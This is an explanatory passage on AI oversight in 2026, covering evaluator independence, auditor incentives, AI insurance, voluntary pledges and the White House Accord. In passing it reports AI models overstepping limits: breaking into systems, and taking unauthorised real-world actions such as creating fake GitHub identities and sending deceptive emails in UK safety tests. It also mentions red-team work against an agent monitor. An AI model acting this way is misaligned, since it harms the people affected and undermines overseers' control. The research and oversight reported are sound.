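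The standard doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or how well a safeguard must work. A company can conform while accepting a risk outsiders would find intolerable, as long as it assessed the risk, put someone in charge of it and followed its own process. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and later found the eleven-month gap in its classifiers and the break-ins by its test models. Neither failure contradicts the certificate, because the standard requires a process for finding and correcting faults, not an absence of faults. The certificate is more useful to a business choosing between small suppliers, some of which may have no process at all.

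### Levels of assurance

Accountants have standard terms for how thorough a check is. In a review, which gives "limited assurance", they mostly ask questions and compare figures, then report that they saw nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. In a full audit, which gives "reasonable assurance", they check samples of records, confirm balances with banks and state that the accounts are fair. AI has no common scale like this, so "independently assessed" can mean a week of testing a chatbot or months of examining a company's records.

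Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and one of Askell's co-authors, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to help fill the gap. AVERI develops standards and doesn't audit companies itself. Its proposal, which Brundage and a large group of co-authors set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), has four AI Assurance Levels:

- At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. This is close to the best current practice.
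- At AAL-2, they get deeper access, look at the organisation as well as its models and take less of what the company tells them on trust.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with more checking and less reliance on the company's good faith.
- At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Governments might want this much before they relied on a treaty about AI.

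The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top levels would need tools that mostly don't exist yet.

A scale like this would let a customer or regulator ask for a level instead of studying an auditor's contract. Companies would also find it harder to present a brief visit as a thorough inspection. But the level describes only how thorough the audit was, and an AAL-2 audit could find terrible practices. A company that advertised its level accurately but withheld the findings would mislead people.

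### What makes an evaluator independent

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for "embedded" evaluators who would work inside developers. More than 100 researchers and others responded with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about the terms on which these evaluators should work.

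The letter says an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings, though ordinary fees are acceptable. Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise, so that the assessment does not rest on a single friendly one. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

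The letter says evaluators should keep editorial control after an evaluation and publish their evidence as well as their findings. A developer could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit. If the findings are bad, the evaluator should be able to take them straight to the board without fear of a lawsuit or losing its funding.

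Several signatories, including Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the non-profit laboratory Transluce, work for organisations that do such evaluations, so they have an obvious interest in generous terms. But most of the conditions would also protect the public from a weak evaluator, and the letter is fairly favourable to developers on one point, because "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything a frontier developer knows about training models.

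How long evaluators stay also matters, because a company can behave well for a few weeks and a short visit may miss the stage of training at which something goes wrong. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly, and argues that evaluators working inside the company can have deeper access under tighter security. Developers have reason to worry about security, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

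### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six also have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

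Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for power, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave.

METR's biggest finding about Anthropic came three weeks later, in the study from which the company removed most of the best evidence. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that more than half of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic had a much broader right to redact this study than it had with the embedded team, which it promised only "narrow" redactions. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on the missing material.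 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, soon asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. On 4 December White (2026), the head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the reasons for not publishing commercial secrets do not justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee.

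Byrne's argument is stronger, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak the evidence. The company had already shown it to one outside organisation on condition of secrecy, so it accepts that such conditions can work. At present, Parliament has to rely on METR's word, as the public does.

METR's independence is easier to verify than its evidence, because it has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen. It did so first on the February report and later on whether the July models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

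### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". Two months later the company signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
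- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work, but the public shouldn't count a supplier that reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers as an independent check.

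Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. The table compares those terms, and some of Apollo's, with the terms for METR's team at Anthropic.

| | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR raises its own money; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
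| Who chooses | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve Transluce's staff |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and employees; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
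| Redaction | Narrow redactions of sensitive material | OpenAI sees Transluce's report first and can ask to remove any non-public information |
| After a bad finding | METR can publish it | Transluce's full report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, until the company dismissed him and two other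 safety staff. He accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Limited projects can also be productive. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found a number of new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. Three weeks and the right files may be enough to answer a specific question, such as whether an agent can get past a particular monitor. They are much less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about, which often come to light through an employee's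 chance remark.

Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as an essential part of the agreement. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, and readers who learn of a refusal can at least draw conclusions from it.

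The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is more serious, because the public has no other way to learn about a model that OpenAI hasn't released. The terms are better on what follows a bad finding, because the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report and can halt a release. That is a more direct remedy than publicity, although the committee still has to be willing to act.

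OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, since publishing that finding wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

Both companies invite their evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A developer that can choose its evaluators has some influence over what they find, even if it never changes their reports.

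### When the client pays

Most auditors and certifiers depend on fees from the companies they judge. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It finds a serious breach and believes that reporting it honestly would end the contract. Keeping quiet is then worth $10 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its silence will be discovered and cost it $50 million in lost business and damages, its expected loss is only $5 million. The condition G < p × L therefore fails for the auditor, as it can for the developer.

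American credit rating agencies provide unusually clear evidence that it matters who pays the evaluator. They once charged the investors who used their ratings, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, so for a while issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other to rate the same bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared these ratings in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater because they were expected to bring larger fees or were of lower quality.

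Credit rating agencies were paid in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Fees were one cause, and another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall together.

Four remedies follow from the auditor's calculation. If a third party assigns the auditor and pays it from a common pool, an honest report costs the auditor nothing and G falls to zero. If the auditor must hand the client over to a rival after a year, G falls to $2 million, less than the expected loss. If the auditor is legally liable for $150 million, the expected loss rises to $15 million and honesty is again more profitable. Random checks by a second auditor raise p.

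*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that tested several of these remedies together on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

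This is the best evidence that changing the payment changes the findings, but it doesn't fully apply to AI. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two good evaluators may disagree for months about whether a model has doubled the speed of research. The experiment was also backed by a regulator that could punish polluting plants. And because the researchers changed several things at once, the main results don't show how much each contributed.

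Each remedy has a drawback. Rotation loses the knowledge an auditor has built up, which would be a problem in AI, where few people can do the work. It is also least effective early in a contract, when the auditor has the most future fees to lose. Heavy liability may lead auditors to refuse difficult clients or write reports too cautious to be useful. Assignment by a third party requires someone the industry can't capture. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law replaced this with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies.

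METR and Transluce avoid the usual conflict of interest because most of their money comes from sources other than the developers they evaluate. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator without access has little to report and, in time, little to show its donors, so access can influence it much as fees influence an auditor. Pooled funding wouldn't solve this. The evaluator would need either a right of access that the developer can't withdraw or enough developers that it could bear to lose one.

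For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company then approved what METR could disclose about it. METR has some bargaining power because a company's refusal to take part in a joint report is conspicuous, but the companies' right to approve disclosures reduces that power.

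### What insurers can price

Insurers have a different incentive from auditors, because they lose money if they underestimate a client's risk. Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $260,000 to cover that plus its costs and profit. If the company can prove that a safeguard halves the risk, the premium falls to $130,000. The company then saves money if the safeguard costs less than $130,000 a year, so it has a reason to install it even if its managers care nothing for safety.

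The insurer needs a way to tell good agents from bad ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wrote a standard called AIUC-1 for this purpose in 2025. It covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns the organisation, AIUC-1 concerns a particular AI agent and requires technical tests, such as attempts to make the agent leak data or invent facts. Testers repeat these at least every three months, because a product can change completely while its certificate is still valid. In early 2026 the voice software company ElevenLabs insured its agents on the basis of AIUC-1 certification.

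The arrangement reduces the client-pays problem but does not remove it. AIUC wants many companies to adopt its standard, which is a reason to make the standard easy to meet. Insurance claims are a reason to make it strict, but only to the extent that whoever decides an agent is safe enough also bears the losses. If another insurer pays the claims, AIUC risks losing its reputation and its partner more than its capital.

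Other insurers are reluctant to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. The main difficulty is that many losses could come at once. If 1,000 companies buy the policy above and their agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $200 million, against $260 million in premiums. If all the agents run on the same model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of fifty. The average annual payout is still $200 million, but the $10 billion year will probably bankrupt the insurer. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one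 company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at the same time.

Insurers also lack a long record of claims, and models change too quickly for one to build up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout and colleagues, GovAI, July 2026) argues that insuring AI agents on a large scale will require shared infrastructure for pricing and managing these risks.

For frontier developers, ordinary insurance does little to prevent the worst outcomes. An insurer whose payout is capped at $300 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $300 million or $300 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Members of a mutual would pay for one another's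 accidents, so each would have a reason to want its rivals' laboratories inspected.

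## Pledges that companies make to governments

A government that can't or doesn't want to pass a law, such as one making insurance compulsory, can ask companies for pledges instead. Leading AI developers have made several since 2023. The latest, the White House Accord, is the US administration's main response to the incidents of summer 2026.

### How a pledge comes about

Officials usually invite a handful of large companies, agree on a short text with them and announce it alongside the companies' executives. The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 were three pages long, and the Accord was two, including a page of signatures.

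A government agency needs legal authority to give a company orders but not to accept its promises, so governments can obtain pledges on subjects that no regulator covers. Because these pledges need no law behind them, there is usually no official who can order a company to keep one. Courts seldom enforce them either, because the pledges are openly voluntary and courts enforce agreements that the parties meant to be legally binding. A company may break consumer law if it misleads customers about what it has promised, but breaking the pledge is not itself the offence.

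A government can announce a pledge within weeks, while a bill might take years and fail. Officials also get regular contact with the companies and may learn about models that the public hasn't seen. The companies get public approval from a president or prime minister, and a say in the wording of rules that may later become law. For example, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" for a national safety framework in the United States. Legislators can thus start from a text that companies helped to negotiate, and smaller developers that took no part in the negotiations have to follow the resulting rules.

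### Promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label sound and images made by AI, publish reports on their models, study harms to society and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

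The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The text set no deadlines, and only the commitment to publish reports required the companies to tell the public anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in the July version, which covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader might therefore never have had any obligations. The September version compared each new model with the best one its own developer had made.

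Biden's officials said they would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments. A law stays in force after a change of president until somebody repeals it, but a pledge loses most of its force if the new officials have no interest in it.

The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks and reporting a model's limits, but companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House text. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire asking developers how they apply the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round that spring, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them, and a developer that never agreed to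 answer breaks no promise if it doesn't.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In March 2025 METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20, so by its count 8 had missed the deadline. One of the 12 was a draft from xAI that covered only future models. xAI said it would finish the document by May but didn't do so until August.

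Twelve of the 20 companies published frameworks, which is more than one might expect from a promise without a penalty. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks in the first half of February, just as the deadline arrived. They may have wanted frameworks anyway, but the timing suggests that a fixed deadline, with governments watching, made them act sooner.

The rest of the Seoul text was harder to apply. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed, and later weakened or dropped similar promises in their own policies. Under the Seoul commitments, nobody was responsible for deciding whether this was a breach, or for settling the British parliamentarians' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

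Chinese developers have mostly made their promises through a state-backed industry alliance. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments that resemble the Western ones, promising to test models, protect data and be more open about risks. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. That assessment deals largely with the content that models may produce, so the pledge covers some dangers that the rules don't. But unlike the American companies, the Chinese companies signed knowing that the state could already keep their products off the market.

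The 2026 summit in New Delhi moved further from catastrophic risk. The declaration that governments signed there endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes fits the Trump administration's position. Developers at the summit made two commitments: to share statistics on how people use AI, and to improve their tests in more languages and settings. Both would be useful, particularly in countries whose languages current tests cover poorly, but neither would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

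### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of any of these pledges. They split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

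Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. They disagreed partly because the commitments were vague. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children".

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

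| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and so passed easily |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities; 5 published safety tests |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
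| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Work on society's greatest problems | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
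| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figure for model weights is the most worrying, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two of the three indicators. (The paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks here, which would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave ten companies at zero.) Each indicator was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

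The researchers also found that some companies had graded themselves generously. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that these covered flaws in its AI systems. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this under public reporting, but thought that sharing information with governments and other companies had to mean more than publishing it.

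The scoring could be generous when the text was vague. A company could earn a point for one good programme while another part of its business worked against the same aim. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### What the scores measure

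These scores measure only the public evidence that companies kept their promises. Suppose one company keeps 24 of its 30 promises but publishes evidence for only 15, and another keeps 15 of 30 and publishes evidence for all 15. Both score 50 per cent. The gap between what companies do and what they publish is likely to be largest for security, where a careful company may have good reasons to keep quiet. A score of zero for protecting model weights could mean that a company left them exposed, or that it guarded them well but published no evidence of it.

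The scores can also overstate what companies do. The researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice that its staff ignored. Only someone with access to the company's records could rule this out.

The study also cannot show that the pledge caused the conduct it found. Companies do some of what they promised for ordinary commercial reasons. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-4 before any company had signed a pledge. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, so companies may have received credit for work they had already finished.

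The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership may help companies score well, or large developers with big safety teams may be more likely both to join and to score well.

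A fairer test of the pledge would compare each company's conduct before and after signing with that of similar companies that didn't sign. That would be difficult, because nearly all the leading American developers signed, and they faced new laws, new rivals and public pressure at the same time. The rush of frameworks in February 2025 is better evidence that a pledge can change behaviour, because the deadline was specific.

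### Three ways to write a better pledge

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. The first is that each commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. A promise to red-team a model commits a company to little unless it specifies which dangers the testers must look for and how hard they must try.

Commitments should also fit the companies that make them. The 2023 commitments were essentially the same for OpenAI, which trains frontier models, as for companies that mostly build products on models trained by others. Asking those companies to guard model weights made little sense. The researchers prefer how a 2024 White House pledge against sexual images made without consent gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different services.

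Finally, outsiders should be able to verify what happened. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after signing to say what they did to meet each commitment and, ideally, which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Anthropic has published a page that matches its actions to its pledges. With a page like this, the company still judges its own success, but critics can see which actions it counts toward each pledge.

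All this would make companies more reluctant to sign a pledge. Vague wording is often what lets 16 companies agree on a text, and a government that insists on precise evidence may get fewer signatures. That would be acceptable if the companies that declined never meant to change anything, but worse if a careless frontier developer stayed out and its rivals then felt less bound by their own promises.

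### Letting the government test models first

Some pledges let the government examine the product itself. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with the government by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a larger scheme.

According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary process for handling such models. The NSA director decides which models count.

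Officials presented the process to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieces together the main terms:

- The process covers closed models, which their developers don't let others download, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
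- A developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several parts of government review it in a secure setting that logs all access. The developer's own staff reportedly have limited access in the meantime.
- Certain "trusted partners" also get early access to the most powerful models, but the list of partners is secret.

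The government cannot approve or block a launch based on the results, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or permits for AI models. Officials can tell the developer what they found, prepare the government's own defences and ask for changes or a delay, but the developer can still release the model without agreeing to either.

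In practice, few companies would ignore a warning from the NSA. Many want government contracts, and all would suffer serious damage to their reputations if a model caused the harm officials had warned about. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a significant system for reviewing models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan the order was turning into a "de facto licensing regime". He may be right about the pressure, but refusing this review would only annoy the government, not break the law as defying a licensing authority would.

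Groups on both the left and right have objected to the framework's secrecy. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, including Public Citizen, R Street and Americans for Prosperity, asked for the rules to be published. The signatories accept that national security may justify withholding some parts, but argue that the public should still know the standards and the procedure. They also argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could give those companies a market advantage and help them capture the regulator. Smaller developers also worry that customers will come to prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

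The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them or to hide what it can do. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the number of days allowed for review. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to run the oversight so that the public can question it.

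The review also appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though the administration worries most about those from China. No American agency could expect a Chinese company to volunteer, but the review apparently leaves out American developers of open models too, and nobody can recall their models after release. The review tests models when they are nearly finished, which is too late to prevent incidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's researchers traced back to early May.

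Government testers can cause accidents too. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. It said that the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, and began building new controls. Its openness is a good example for the American reviewers, who have not promised to publish any reports.

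### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Accord goes beyond testing and asks companies to change how they manage risk. Trump and six executives signed it over lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

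1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
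4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design is sensible because each layer can catch what the previous one missed. Banks use a similar arrangement, in which one group manages a risk, a second checks the first, and auditors check both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the first three layers independently catches 70 per cent of serious faults. Together they would miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. But if the internal team and the auditor rely on the same incomplete logs, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the share missed could be nearer 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Anthropic had both internal reviewers and outside evaluators during the eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

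The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text says the measures may eventually be worth turning into laws or regulations, but the companies commit to them regardless. The pledge creates no new legal requirement and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both had signed pledges in 2023 and in Seoul. Both develop their own models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers depend on. No Chinese or European developer signed it. The Accord could still cover most of the danger if its signatories make the most capable models, which is broadly true today. If a company that had not signed caught up, the Accord would cover less of the danger, and its signatories would have an excuse to loosen their own controls.

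### A task force and a timetable

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Apart from its demand for prompt notice of incidents, the force's main achievement so far has been getting dates from the companies.

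It did so at a meeting with all six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to. The list names SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
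| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

A company must hire its auditor by 31 December, but it need only aim to hold the board meeting a month later. The timetable also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet its deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and not receive the first findings until a year later, after it had released several more models.

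The order of the dates is also a problem, because auditors need a standard to audit against and the companies have until the end of January to put their minimum standards in place. An auditor hired in December could usefully spend the first month studying the company's systems. But it could also end up helping to write the standards it will later apply, and would then be partly judging its own advice.

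### How the Accord measures up

The Accord does better than the 2023 commitments on some of the points that Wang and colleagues raised. Its text is not very precise, because it doesn't define words such as "robust" and "independent" or state how much risk is acceptable. But it promises that models won't break into other systems, and outsiders can tell if one does, at least when a victim notices. The December timetable adds concrete steps that can be checked, since it is much easier to establish whether Meta has hired an auditor than whether it has empowered its trust and safety team.

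The Accord is also better targeted. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so businesses that only use those models don't have to guard weights they don't hold. But its requirements are the same for every company it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI already had internal safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees when they signed, so they could meet much of the Accord without changing what they did. The fourth layer is more demanding for Meta. An independent committee there could report a problem, but Zuckerberg's votes let him replace the directors who sit on it. Nvidia, whose main business is chips, has different risks. A pledge tailored to each company would put more weight on the power of Meta's committee and less on whether OpenAI has one.

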